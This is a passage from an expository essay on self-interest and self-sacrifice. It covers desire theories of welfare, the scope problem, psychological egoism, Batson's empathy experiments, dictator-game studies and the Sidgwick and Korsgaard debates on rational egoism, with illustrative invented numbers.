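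Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the father's desire to see his sons through college has a strength of 50 and his desire to stay alive has a strength of 30. If he lives, he has another 30 years, and in each he satisfies desires worth 10 points and fails to satisfy desires worth 4. The years before his decision are the same either way, so we can leave them out.

| | He dies | He lives |
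|---|---|---|
| His sons go to college | +50 | −50 |
| He stays alive | −30 | +30 |
| **Total for the desires he has when he chooses** | **+20** | **−20** |
| Distress in his last moments | −5 | |
| Guilt about his sons | | −20 |
| Desires satisfied in the next 30 years | | +300 |
| Desires unsatisfied in the next 30 years | | −120 |
| **Total for the whole life** | **+15** | **+140** |

The father chooses to die because that best satisfies the desires he has at the time. But living would be much better for him over his whole life, by 140 to 15. He can know this and still choose to die, because the desires he would have over the next 30 years count toward his welfare but do not move him now. (The table counts his sons' education as good for him even though he is dead by then. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can benefit the dead. Without those 50 points, dying scores −35, which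 makes the sacrifice even larger.)

Heathwood also has a reason for his version that is unrelated to self-sacrifice. People change their minds about what kind of life they want. At 40 the father might prefer the short life, and at 70 he might be glad he had not chosen it. Life Preferentism would then imply that how good the same life is for him overall depends on when we ask. Heathwood thinks this makes no more sense than saying that the length of a life depends on when we ask.

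Heathwood argues that a person can prefer one life while vividly aware that another would satisfy more of his desires. For example, people put off going to the dentist even when they know they will regret it. That might only be weakness of will, so he adds another example. An evil genius offers a benevolent woman two lives. In one, she lives in luxury and wants to, while everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes. In either life, she wouldn't care how other people were doing. She can see that the life of luxury would satisfy far more of her desires, but she can't bring herself to choose it.

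Heathwood has therefore shown that a desire theory can allow self-sacrifice, but it may not count enough acts as self-sacrifice. Suppose the father had only nine years left instead of 30, and the other numbers stayed the same. Living would then score 14 and dying would still score 15. According to the theory, his death would be slightly better for him and so would not be a sacrifice, although most people would probably still call it one.

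### Sacrifices that cost nothing later

Heathwood considers a similar objection, based on a case in which the agent's choice doesn't affect the rest of her life. Alice can spend Friday night at a disco with her friends or volunteer at a soup kitchen. She badly wants to go dancing, but she thinks volunteering is the right thing to do, so she spends the whole evening at the soup kitchen. Since she stays by choice, it seems that she must want to be there more than at the disco. It also seems to follow that she satisfies her desires better by volunteering and sacrifices nothing.

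Heathwood replies that this last step is a mistake. How good the disco would have been for Alice depends on the desires she would have had there, not on how much she wants to be there while serving soup. Suppose that at the soup kitchen she wants to be there with a strength of 10 and wants to be dancing with a strength of 8. Her evening scores 10 − 8 = 2. At the disco, she would have wanted to keep dancing with her partner and to hear the song, and she would have thought less about the soup kitchen. If her desires to be at the disco had risen to 15 and her desire to be at the soup kitchen had fallen to 4, the evening would have scored 15 − 4 = 11. In that case, volunteering was a sacrifice even though it was what she most wanted to do.

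A critic can change the story so that Alice would have spent the whole time at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen. Heathwood agrees that volunteering would then not make her worse off, but he does not find this hard to believe. She would be doing what she most wanted, losing nothing later, and avoiding an evening she would not have wanted much once there. We can admire her for volunteering without supposing that it was bad for her.

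In *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues that this explanation does not fit how some sacrifices feel. He imagines a volunteer who spends a sunny day on a dull but important leafleting campaign about air pollution instead of sitting in the park. Heathwood could call this a sacrifice because of the desires that the volunteer would have satisfied in the park. But the volunteer feels that he is going against his strongest desires while he hands out the leaflets, and Mariqueo-Russell suggests that this feeling is correct. On his view, desires do not always motivate people in proportion to their strength, so people sometimes voluntarily do what they want less.

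Mariqueo-Russell's evidence comes partly from severe depression. One depressed man wanted so much to be at his son's wedding that he had electroshock therapy to prepare, although he had always hated the idea. When the day came, he couldn't get out of bed. It is hard to believe that he didn't really want to go. His case is good evidence that a strong desire can fail to move someone, but weaker evidence about the volunteer, who is healthy and acts on what is supposedly the weaker desire. If Mariqueo-Russell is right about the volunteer too, people don't always do what they most want, and the original argument fails at its first step.

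### The scope problem

Derek Parfit described a case that is difficult for desire theories even though nobody in it makes a sacrifice. He meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never finds out. If satisfying any desire is good for the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this the scope problem, because people want many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. Adding up desires over a whole life does not solve it, since the total still includes the stranger's recovery.

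The father with nine years left raises the same problem. On a desire theory, dying is better for him only because his sons' education counts as a benefit to him. Desire theorists can avoid this result by limiting which desires count.

Overvold counts only desires for things that could not happen unless the agent existed at the time. The desire to enjoy a meal counts, but Parfit's desire that a stranger recover and the father's desire that his sons go to college do not, because these things could happen even if the person who wanted them no longer existed. If we leave only the sons' education out of the father's totals, they are −35 for dying and 64 for living nine more years, so his death is clearly a sacrifice.

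But Overvold's rule excludes too much. Von Kriegstein gives the example of an author who wants people to appreciate her books. Their appreciation seems good for her if it comes while she is alive, but it could also come after her death, so the rule excludes it. Heathwood makes a similar point about sports fans, whose team could win without them. Overvold could correctly reply that the victory makes the fans happy and that their desire for their own happiness counts, but his rule still implies that the victory itself does not benefit them.

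The rule also includes too much. A desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars passes the test, since nobody can live in a universe without existing. The desire to do one's duty also passes, as Barrett (2025) points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*. So if the soldier on the grenade wanted above all to do his duty, his death may have been in his interest. Brandt (1991), in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, saw that on this view acting morally might never be against the self-interest of someone who cares enough about it. He called the idea ingenious but "a bit counterintuitive". The wording of a desire can matter too. The father's desire that his sons go to college does not count, but a desire to provide for them himself would, though he might not notice the difference.

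### Wanting and being attracted

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, proposes a limit that depends on how a person wants something rather than on what they want. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you couldn't eat another thing, and your friend takes the slice. You go on craving it all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. Heathwood thinks you acted against your own interest. Your later desires do not explain why, because giving up the slice did not stop you from satisfying any of them.

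His solution is to distinguish two senses of "want". In the behavioral sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to bring about, so anyone who does something voluntarily wants to do it. In the other sense, people want what genuinely attracts them. Heathwood borrows the philosopher Justin Gosling's example of a man who longs for a walk in the country but goes, with a sinking heart, to visit a depressed acquaintance. The man wants to make the visit, but only in the behavioral sense. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. You were attracted to the slice but not to the thought of your friend eating it, so you lost something by giving it away.

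This distinction also shows what may be wrong with the argument that informed people always do what is best for them. By definition, people do what they most want if "want" has the behavioral sense, which is close to Overvold's broad sense. But the claim that getting what one wants is good for one is much more plausible if "want" means genuine attraction. The argument has to switch between the two senses, much as the argument about utility switched between preferences and welfare.

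Heathwood's limit has trouble with people who make sacrifices gladly. Mariqueo-Russell gives the example of parents who are enthusiastic about sacrificing themselves to save their children from terrible harm. If such a parent dies young, Heathwood can still say that the parent loses many years of satisfied desires. But this doesn't help with the father who has only nine years left. The thought of his sons at college attracts him more than anything else, so all 50 points count and dying still scores higher, by 15 to 14. The more eagerly he gives up those years, the less he seems to sacrifice. Heathwood accepts a similar result about the pizza, where it is easier to accept than it is about nine years of life. If you would have loved to see your friend enjoy the slice and felt guilty about eating it yourself, then giving it away may have been best for you.

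Heathwood also considers a being that pursues goals without finding any of them attractive. If it tries to win a chess game and succeeds, he says, winning does not benefit it, because, like IBM's chess-playing computer Deep Blue, it would not have minded losing. On this view, such a being has goals but no self-interest. *Desire-fulfilment and consciousness* (2025) argues instead that if getting what one wants is good for one, there are good reasons to think that even some individuals with no capacity for consciousness have a welfare.

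### Wanting something for one's own sake

Barrett proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that the person wants it for his or her own sake. Philosophers usually describe a desire by saying who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds a fourth element, the person for whose sake one has the desire. He imagines a woman who is up for an award and accuses her father of wanting her to win for his sake and not for hers. Her father could want her to win just as strongly for either person's sake, but the two desires are clearly different.

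One might explain the difference by saying that the father wants the award only as a means, either to his own pride or to his daughter's happiness. Barrett replies that final goals can differ in the same way. If a friend's child is in danger, you can want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for your friend's sake or for nobody's in particular, and in each case you may want the child's safety as an end.

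This explains most of the earlier cases. Parfit presumably wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery did not benefit Parfit. If the father wanted his sons to go to college for their own sake, his death was a sacrifice. A soldier who does his duty for his comrades' sake gains nothing by it, but if he also wants to be upright for his own sake, doing his duty is good for him in that respect.

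The proposal might seem circular. If wanting something for my own sake means wanting it because it is good for me, Barrett has explained welfare in terms of welfare. He answers that wanting something for someone's sake can differ from wanting it because it is good for them. A parent might admit that a grown child is very well off living a life of debauchery, but still want, for the child's own sake, the child to become virtuous, even if this would make the child somewhat worse off. This is a reasonable reply, but Barrett does not explain what it is to want something for someone's sake. He thinks it is probably a basic psychological fact that needs no further explanation.

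Parents are a harder problem for Barrett. Von Kriegstein had argued that parents benefit when their children prosper, even if they want this purely for the children's sake. Barrett replies that people in close relationships usually want the other person to do well for their own sake as well as the other's, as when a parent tells a child, "please wear a helmet for me". That is probably true of most parents. But if a parent wanted a child to succeed only for the child's sake, the success would not in itself be good for the parent, however much it meant to them.

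Barrett also has to deal with someone who wants a stranger to recover for his own sake, without feeling any connection to the stranger. He compares this desire to wanting to count blades of grass. Desire theorists already need an account of pointless desires, and he thinks they can apply the same account here.

Von Kriegstein doubts that there is a sharp line between desires that matter to welfare and those that do not. In his variations on Parfit's case, one person never thinks of the stranger again, another secretly gives some money toward the medical bills, and another starts a research foundation and spends most of his time on it. He thinks the stranger's recovery does nothing for the first person, something for the second and more for the third. On his view, a desire matters more to a person's welfare the more committed they are to achieving its object. This view seems right about the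 stranger. But people who give up a great deal for a cause are usually very committed to it, so the more they give up, the more they tend to benefit from its success. Von Kriegstein maintains that self-sacrifice is still possible on his view.

### How far goals and self-interest can separate

The table shows when an informed person can knowingly choose what is worse for him or her on each theory of welfare.

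| What welfare consists in | When an informed choice can be against one's own interest |
|---|---|
| The life one prefers when fully informed | Never |
| Satisfying one's desires over a whole life | When another option would satisfy more desires overall, including ones that the person does not have yet |
| Satisfying desires that require one's own existence (Overvold) | When the person acts for something that could happen without him or her, but perhaps not when the person's strongest desire is to do his or her duty |
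| Getting what genuinely attracts one (Heathwood) | When the person gives up something more attractive, now or later |
| Getting what one wants for one's own sake (Barrett) | When the person puts someone else's sake, or nobody's, ahead of his or her own |
| Pleasure | When another option would be more pleasant overall |
| Goods on an objective list | When another option would bring more of those goods |
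| Objective goods that one also wants or enjoys | When another option would bring more goods of which both are true |

The last of these theories is a hybrid, on which goals and self-interest can differ in two ways. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains that, on hybrid theories, something benefits a person only if it has objective value and the person has a favorable attitude toward it. People may therefore get what they want and gain nothing because it is worthless, or miss out on something valuable that would not have benefited them because they did not care about it.

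If virtue is on an objective list and counts for more than a long life, the soldier who pushed his comrade onto the grenade got what he most wanted but was worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this view seems implausible and paternalistic when applied to someone who prefers to ignore other people's troubles and has no false beliefs about the consequences. He may have a duty to help them, but that does not make helping good for him.

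## Whether people have goals beyond their own welfare

On most theories of welfare, people can knowingly choose what is worse for them. But if psychological egoism were true, they would want only their own welfare for its own sake, and the instrumental theory and rational egoism would rarely differ on what it is rational for them to do.

Thomas Hobbes held in the 17th century that people ultimately pursue only their own welfare, a view called psychological egoism. He wrote that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains why egoism would matter for morality and politics. Immanuel Kant thought that actions have moral worth only if people do them from duty. If egoism is true, nobody ever acts from duty in his sense, and governments can encourage public spirit only by giving people selfish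 reasons for it.

Psychologists usually ask whether people are ever altruistic, meaning that they want someone else's welfare as a final goal. But psychological egoism could be false even if nobody were altruistic. Some people may have other final goals, such as taking revenge, doing their duty or preserving great works of art. Any such goal is enough to make the instrumental theory conflict with rational egoism.

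### Butler's argument

Joseph Butler, an 18th-century bishop, famously argued that people could not get any welfare if welfare were all they wanted. Suppose a woman benefits from playing hockey. According to Butler, she would get nothing out of it unless she wanted to play hockey for its own sake. Similarly, she would get nothing out of helping people unless she wanted them to do well. Her welfare comes from getting these things, so it can't be the only thing she wants.

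The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the egoist's reply. An egoist can agree that she wants to play hockey, since this is a desire about her own life, and her welfare may simply consist in satisfying such desires. As for helping, she must want something in order to benefit from it, but it need not be that other people do well. She may want to be the one who helps them because she likes having power. (It is also doubtful that every benefit depends on an earlier desire. People can enjoy a smell they have never thought about.)

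So Butler's argument shows at most that people want particular things, not that any of those things lie outside their own lives. It does answer one common argument for egoism, that people who help others must have been after pleasure because they are pleased when they succeed. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, draw much the same distinction as von Kriegstein: pleasure can result from helping without being the goal.

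### Do people give consistently?

Economists study unselfish behavior with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another person who has no say. Someone who cared only about money for himself would keep it all. In a 1994 study by Forsythe and colleagues, people gave away an average of 22% of $5 and 23% of $10.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether such giving is consistent enough for a utility function to describe it. They had 176 students from economics courses each decide how to divide tokens with an anonymous fellow student under eight different sets of terms, or 11 in the last of the five sessions. The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid the students accordingly. A token could be worth more to one student than to the other, so giving the other student a dollar cost between 25 cents and four dollars.

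GARP stands for the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a student chooses division A when she could have had division B, she directly reveals a preference for A over B. If she also chooses B when she could have had C, she indirectly reveals a preference for A over C. A student satisfies GARP if, after revealing a preference for one division over another, directly or indirectly, she never chooses the second when she could have had the first with tokens to spare. Unlike the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, GARP does not concern lotteries.

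Here is an invented student who violates it. She has 60 tokens in each decision.

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a token she keeps | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| Value of a token she passes | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| Her choice | Keep 10, pass 50 | Keep 50, pass 10 |
| She gets | $2 | $5 |
| The other student gets | $5 | $2 |
| Cost of the division she chose in the other decision | 45 tokens | 45 tokens |

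In decision 1, she chose $2 for herself and $5 for the other student, though she could have had $5 for herself and $2 for the other student, with 15 tokens left over to make either of them richer. In decision 2, she chose $5 for herself and $2 for the other student, though she could have had her decision 1 division, again with 15 tokens left over. She gave more when giving was more expensive, and no utility function that increases with both people's money can explain these choices. She would have satisfied GARP if she had kept most of her tokens in decision 1 and passed most of them in decision 2.

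Of the 176 real students, 158 made no inconsistent choices, and for another 14 the tiniest change in their choices would have removed the violation of GARP. Andreoni and Miller measured how serious a student's violations were by how much the student's budgets would have to shrink to eliminate them. The invented student would score 45/60 = 0.75 on this measure, where 1 is the best score. Only three real students scored below the threshold of 0.95. Luck doesn't explain this consistency, since 78% of simulated people who chose at random violated the axioms in the eight-decision version, and 95% did in the longer one.

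The students were consistent in different ways. In this table, s is the student's own payoff and o is the other student's.

| What the student maximizes | Utility function | Students who fit exactly | Students who fit exactly or came closest to this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | s | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| The smaller of the two payoffs, by always dividing the money equally | the lesser of s and o | 14.2% | 30.4% |
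| Total money, by giving each token to whoever gains more from it | s + o | 6.2% | 22.4% |

In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment, Eckel (2021) says the main finding is that gifts respond to their price and to the giver's budget much as purchases do. The students who maximized total money are the clearest example, since they gave a stranger everything when giving was cheap and kept everything when it was expensive.

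Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, which is correct if "altruism" means giving money away and "rational" means consistent. But they also ask whether "this unselfish and altruistic behavior is indeed self-interested". They mean only whether a well-behaved set of preferences could explain it, so they use "self-interested" for what economists call utility maximization. An equal division may come from a student who cares about fairness, or from one who would feel mean if she kept more. The same utility function describes both, as long as each is consistent.

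There is some evidence that people give partly to look good. Andreoni and Miller mention two dictator games with a double-blind procedure, under which even the experimenters can't tell who gave what. People gave an average of only 9% in one game and 15% in the other. This suggests that concern for reputation explains some giving in ordinary dictator games, though people still gave something when nobody could find out.

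Some students also gave up money to make others worse off. In the last session, 34 students saw fixed divisions of points, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for someone else, and chose how much each point would be worth, up to 10 cents. In that example, choosing 6 cents instead of 10 would reduce the student's payment from $1 to $0.60 and the other person's from $13 to $7.80. Eight students chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when the other person had more points. Perhaps they wanted the other person to have less as a final goal, which would be neither selfish nor altruistic. But an egoist can say they were paying to relieve their own envy, so we need a way to test motives as well as choices.

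### Batson's experiments

The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades trying to separate unselfish motives from selfish ones. Batson and Shaw explain his method with a story about Suzie, who loves music and has suddenly become attentive to her rich colleague Frank. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she invites John. Once she could go without Frank, her choice showed that she had been attentive to him because she wanted to go to the concert.

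Batson applied this method to empathy, by which he means warm and compassionate feelings for someone in need. People who feel empathy are more likely to help. He thinks this is because empathy makes them want the other person's welfare for its own sake, but they might instead be helping to get something for themselves. In each experiment, he gave some people a way to get the supposed benefit without helping. If they wanted only that benefit, we would expect them not to help.

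A 1981 experiment tested whether people help because watching someone suffer is unpleasant. Students watched a woman called Elaine receive electric shocks on what they thought was live television, though she was an actress on tape. She said a childhood trauma had made her especially sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student to take her place. Some students knew they would have to watch eight more rounds if they refused, and others knew they could leave. To vary empathy, the experimenters gave each student a questionnaire showing that Elaine's values were either very similar to the student's own or very different. Low-empathy students were less likely to help if they could leave, but high-empathy students usually helped either way.

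When students in a later experiment learned that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who felt empathy helped less if they could easily leave. This is compatible with Batson's view, because people can want to help Elaine for her own sake without wanting it more than anything else.

One objection to the Elaine experiment is that leaving the room may not end the observer's distress. If your mother were in agony and you walked out, you would not expect to stop thinking about her. High-empathy students may have helped because they expected to keep thinking about Elaine if they left. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people thought it would be to forget the victim. People who felt empathy still tended to help even when they thought forgetting would be easy.

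Another possibility is that people help because they fear what others will think. In a 1986 study by Fultz and colleagues, female undergraduates read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. To increase empathy, the experimenters asked some of them to imagine how Janet felt, while others concentrated on how she got her message across. The students then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. The rest answered in a sealed envelope and believed that nobody would know. Even when they thought their answers were secret, the students who felt more empathy offered Janet more time.

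*Empirical Approaches to Altruism* suggests that some people may help because they fear divine punishment, especially for ignoring someone they feel empathy for. Batson's experiments have not systematically excluded this explanation, and the experimenters could not make anyone believe that the choice was secret from God. Fear of divine punishment can't explain why people who don't believe in it help, but it may explain why some of the students helped.

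It is harder to test whether people help to avoid guilt than whether they help to avoid punishment by others, because people can't hide a refusal from themselves. Batson's team instead gave people an excuse for refusing. In one study, students saw a form showing how many of seven earlier students had promised to help a young woman. If only two had promised, refusing should have felt less shameful than if five had. Students who felt little empathy were less likely to help when they had this excuse, but students who felt more empathy were not.

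The team also offered students a chance to take the remaining shocks for someone else, but only if they did well enough on a qualifying task. Some students believed that most people passed, and others that most people failed. When the standard was difficult, somebody who wanted only to avoid guilt could volunteer, not try very hard and blame the test. Low-empathy students did worse when the standard was difficult, but high-empathy students did better. This is perhaps the strongest of Batson's results, because the high-empathy students tried harder to receive electric shocks when they had an excuse not to. An egoist might reply that high-empathy students expected to feel guilty about not trying, but would then need evidence that they expected this and low-empathy students did not.

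Finally, people might help because they want to feel proud of themselves. Batson's team told students that they would be able to save someone from shocks without giving anything up. Half of the students later learned that they would not get to help. Some students in each half also learned that the person no longer faced any shocks. Anyone who wanted to feel proud should have been disappointed to lose the chance to help. But the mood of the high-empathy students improved more when the person escaped the shocks than when the person did not, even if the students had done nothing to help.

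This result doesn't rule out that participants wanted to share in the person's relief, as K. D. Smith and colleagues suggested in 1989. They would feel that pleasure whether the relief came from good luck or from their own help. To test this explanation, experimenters have to ask for help from people who will never learn how things turned out.

### How much do the experiments show?

By 2011, Batson thought that no known egoistic explanation or combination of explanations could account for the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his experiments "very bad news for psychological egoism", but *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* is more cautious about whether they establish altruism.

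Many of the experiments were small, and psychologists have had trouble replicating small studies in recent years. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) therefore registered their plans in advance and tested 680 people online. They found clear evidence that empathy makes people more likely to help. The basic effect is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but egoists can accept it as long as they can explain it by a selfish motive.

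Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1997 that people help when they feel at one with the other person. If I no longer distinguish between myself and the person I help, perhaps I am really helping myself. They measured this feeling by asking people to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say how far they would use the word "we" for the relationship. But a woman who chooses two overlapping circles does not believe that she is the other person. A 30-year-old who saves for her old age is helping herself because she will be the same person at 70, whereas someone else is a different person, however similar the two may be. When Batson's team repeated the research with what they considered better methods, empathy again predicted helping.

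*Empirical Approaches to Altruism* also points out that people may help because they want to uphold a moral principle or follow the norms of their culture. Batson has not excluded these motives, so it may be too early to say that the students wanted Elaine's welfare for its own sake. But this doesn't help egoists, because a person who wants to be fair for its own sake has a final goal beyond their own welfare. If some people help out of habit, without any final goal, egoism would be false as a theory of all behavior, but this would not show that anyone has an unselfish goal.

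Research on young children partly avoids the problem of hidden beliefs. Warneken and Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. They do this without a reward and when their parents are absent. Children of that age probably aren't managing their reputations or worrying about divine punishment. They may still hope for approval, because adults have rewarded them for helping before. Nobody has tested this possibility as carefully as Batson tested his students.

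Even if children learn to help because adults reward them, they can still develop unselfish desires, because where a desire came from doesn't determine what it aims at. A child who comes to want other people to be happy, even when she expects nothing in return, has an unselfish goal. Egoists would have to show that such desires fade once they no longer bring rewards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no evidence of this has appeared.

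### Evolution and parental care

Biologists call behavior altruistic when it reduces an organism's own reproductive success and increases that of others, whatever the organism wants, if it wants anything. A mother who loves her children for their own sake is psychologically altruistic, but she usually isn't biologically altruistic, because her care helps her own descendants survive. Some popular writers claim that natural selection makes altruism impossible, since selfish organisms would leave more descendants, but this argument doesn't rule out psychological altruism.

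In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argue that evolution probably did produce psychological altruism. They compare three ways in which evolution could have made parents look after their children:

- A parent who notices that the child is in distress feels bad, and helps in order to feel better.
- A parent wants the child to do well for the child's sake.
- A parent has both motives.

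The selfish motive may not lead a parent to help a distressed child. The parent may notice the distress without feeling bad, may not feel bad enough to act, or may think that something other than helping would bring more relief. Sober and Wilson argue that parents would help more reliably if they cared about the child directly, whether or not they also had the selfish motive. Since children depend on parental care, natural selection would probably have favored parents who cared directly.

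Stich, Doris and Roedder, in *Altruism*, are among the critics of this argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, evolution does not always supply a backup, which is why people have only one liver. Evolution also often relies on feelings. People run from danger because they are afraid, not just because they believe there is danger, and the fear is usually strong enough to make them run. A direct desire for the child's welfare can be too weak, just as the parent's distress can.

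Some invented numbers show why the last point matters. Suppose that the selfish motive has three steps, each of which works 95% of the time regardless of the others. The parent then helps about 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). If a parent with only the direct desire cares enough to help 80% of the time, the selfish parent is more reliable despite the extra steps. Sober and Wilson's argument therefore depends on how strong the direct desire was in our ancestors, which nobody has measured. Having both motives might well be better than having either one, but it doesn't follow that evolution produced both. The argument makes unselfish parental love unsurprising, but Batson's experiments are better evidence that unselfish motives exist.

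### Predominant egoism

The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a weaker view, predominant egoism, on which people only rarely act unselfishly. When they do, they usually either make a small sacrifice for a large benefit to others or help friends, family or favorite causes. Predominant egoism is not trivially true, since it would be false if people often made large sacrifices for strangers. It allows for the soldier on the grenade and for Kravinsky as rare exceptions. It fits Batson's finding that people became less willing to take Elaine's place when the shocks were more painful.

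Predominant egoism is much more plausible than psychological egoism, but it doesn't make the instrumental theory and rational egoism agree. Kavka would expect a person who can save someone from drowning by getting a sleeve wet to be unselfish, and the two theories still disagree about that rescue if the rescuer gains nothing from it. The exception for family and friends may not be rare, since many parents make decisions about their children every day.

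## Arguments that reason requires self-interest

Rational egoists need to show that people who can act unselfishly against their own interests, as Kravinsky apparently did, have no good reason to do so. They can't argue that nobody is able to pursue anything but their own welfare, since people seem to have other goals too.

### The case for egoism

For centuries, many philosophers thought self-interest had a special authority over what people ought to do. Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, describes several versions of this idea among British philosophers from Hobbes to Bentham. Some were rational egoists. Others thought an act was rational only if no alternative would be better for the agent, but that it might need to meet other conditions too. A third group thought morality and self-interest were equally basic sources of reasons. Almost all of them tried hard to show that morality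 and self-interest never conflict.

This history is weaker evidence for egoism than it seems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, some of these philosophers stressed the rewards of virtue to motivate people, not because they thought the rewards made virtue reasonable. Many also believed God made sure that people benefited in the end from acting morally. They never had to decide what a person should do when acting morally brought no benefit, so we can't be sure what they would have said.

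A better argument starts from how people justify what they do. Suppose a man tells a friend he is going to the dentist, and the friend keeps asking why. He says his tooth will get worse if he doesn't go, it will then hurt, and he will be better off without the pain. It would be odd for the friend to ask why being better off matters, because "It will make me better off" seems to be a complete answer. Egoists can say that an ultimate reason should look like this.

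But this shows only that a person's own welfare is a reason, not that it is the only one. If the man had jumped into a river and his friend had asked why, "a child was drowning" would also have been a complete answer.

### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took egoism more seriously than most of its later critics did, though he was not simply an egoist. He compared three methods of deciding what to do. Egoists aim at their own greatest happiness, utilitarians aim at the greatest happiness of everyone, and intuitionists follow moral principles that seem self-evident. Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, asks why Sidgwick ended up with a conflict between only two of them. Part of the reason is that Sidgwick thought intuitionism and utilitarianism could be reconciled. When he examined common moral rules closely, he found that the truly self-evident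 ones supported utilitarianism. For example, the clear part of justice is that we should not treat people differently unless we have grounds that apply to everyone.

Egoism was harder to reconcile with utilitarianism. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from everyone's point of view, a utilitarian can reply that other people's happiness is just as good, so he ought to promote that too. But Sidgwick points out in *The Methods of Ethics* that the egoist can avoid this reply by claiming only that his own happiness is what *he* ought to pursue. In a famous passage, Sidgwick calls the distinction between one person and another "real and fundamental". He adds that he therefore cares about how his own life goes in a way that he doesn't care about anyone else's. He does not see how anyone could prove that this distinction shouldn't determine what it is ultimately rational for a person to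 pursue.

It is not clear how much this passage supports egoism. Utilitarians agree that each person has a separate history, separate memories and perhaps a special way of knowing what he or she feels, but they still think that everyone's happiness counts equally. In *Sidgwick's Distinction Passage*, Shaver (2020) suggests that Sidgwick was answering Arthur Schopenhauer, who had attacked egoism by denying that there are separate individuals. On this reading, Sidgwick was defending something that egoism presupposes, not egoism itself. Even on other readings, he says only that he can't see how to prove the egoist wrong. His positive reasons for taking egoism seriously were that it seemed plausible to him, perhaps even self-evident, and that many other people accepted it.

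Sidgwick also found it self-evident that other people's happiness is as worthy of pursuit as one's own. This principle of benevolence and the principle of prudence form his dualism of practical reason. They conflict in the case of the woman who can pay for a stranger's treatment, if we now suppose that the treatment is certain to work and that paying would lower her welfare by 4 and raise the stranger's by 30. Benevolence requires her to pay, but prudence requires her to keep the money. Sidgwick thought it irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. He concluded that morality could be completely rational only if somebody could show that prudence and benevolence always agree. Experience suggests that they don't, so the proof would have to depend on something that experience can't confirm, such as a moral order in which nobody loses in the end by doing right.

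The contradiction disappears if the two principles give reasons of different strengths instead of absolute requirements. The woman would then have some reason to keep her money and a stronger one to save the stranger. Kravinsky weighed his own risk against a stranger's life in much this way. But treating the principles like this means giving up egoism, because a rational egoist thinks the stranger's 30 units count for nothing in themselves.

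### Does egoism follow from taking the means to one's ends?

Some egoists think they don't need a self-evident principle, because egoism is just the instrumental theory applied consistently. People have many desires, and the egoist advises them to satisfy as many of the important ones as they can. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that these egoists are mistaken. She criticizes the principle that people ought to maximize the satisfaction of their own desires and interests, which is the same as rational egoism on the simplest desire theory of welfare.

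Her argument has five steps:

1. The instrumental principle requires people to take the means to their ends, but it doesn't set any ends.
2. Maximum satisfaction is a further end, which can conflict with satisfying a particular desire.
3. Egoism could follow from the instrumental principle only if these conflicts were not real, because people "really" wanted only what fits with their happiness.
4. If people really wanted only that, nobody could knowingly violate the egoistic principle.
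5. If nobody can knowingly violate a principle, it is not a principle about what people ought to do.

Suppose a man addicted to heroin wants to take some tonight (a desire of strength 9). He also wants to keep his job (strength 6) and see his daughter this weekend (strength 5). If he takes the heroin, he will lose the job and miss the visit. The instrumental principle requires him to find a dealer if his end is the heroin, and to stay away from dealers if his end is the job. It doesn't determine which end he should choose. The egoist says that he ought to stay sober because 6 + 5 is more than 9, but this assumes that he should aim for the largest total.

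The egoist may object that total satisfaction is not a new goal, since it consists of things the addict already wants. Korsgaard compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that the happiness of all is desirable because each person desires their own happiness. Maximizing everyone's happiness may require sacrificing mine, and then it is no use telling me that mine was part of the total. Similarly, the addict's maximum satisfaction leaves out what he wants most tonight, so he can ask why he should give that up for the sake of the total.

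Egoists can avoid the question by denying that the addict really wants the heroin. Korsgaard contrasts him with someone who is about to drink white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. We could rightly tell that person, "You don't really want to drink that," since he wants vodka. But the addict knows what heroin is and still wants it. She calls the idea that people have only well-behaved desires "not only false but hilarious". If we are tempted to say that the addict doesn't really want heroin, she thinks this is because we believe he *shouldn't* want it. That is a belief about his ends, and the instrumental principle can't support it.

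Even if people really wanted only what fits with their happiness, that would not help the egoist. Someone who adds vermouth and olives to the vinegar is mistaken about what is in the glass, but the action makes sense given that belief. If the psychological claim were true, the addict would be in the same position. He would be taking heroin because he had miscalculated its effects, and he would stop wanting it once he understood them. "You ought to see a dentist" would then mean only that you would go if you understood your situation. Korsgaard compares this to the "ought" in "he ought to be home by now", which expresses an expectation, not advice. We might also be able to predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticized, but that wouldn't make it rational to do so.

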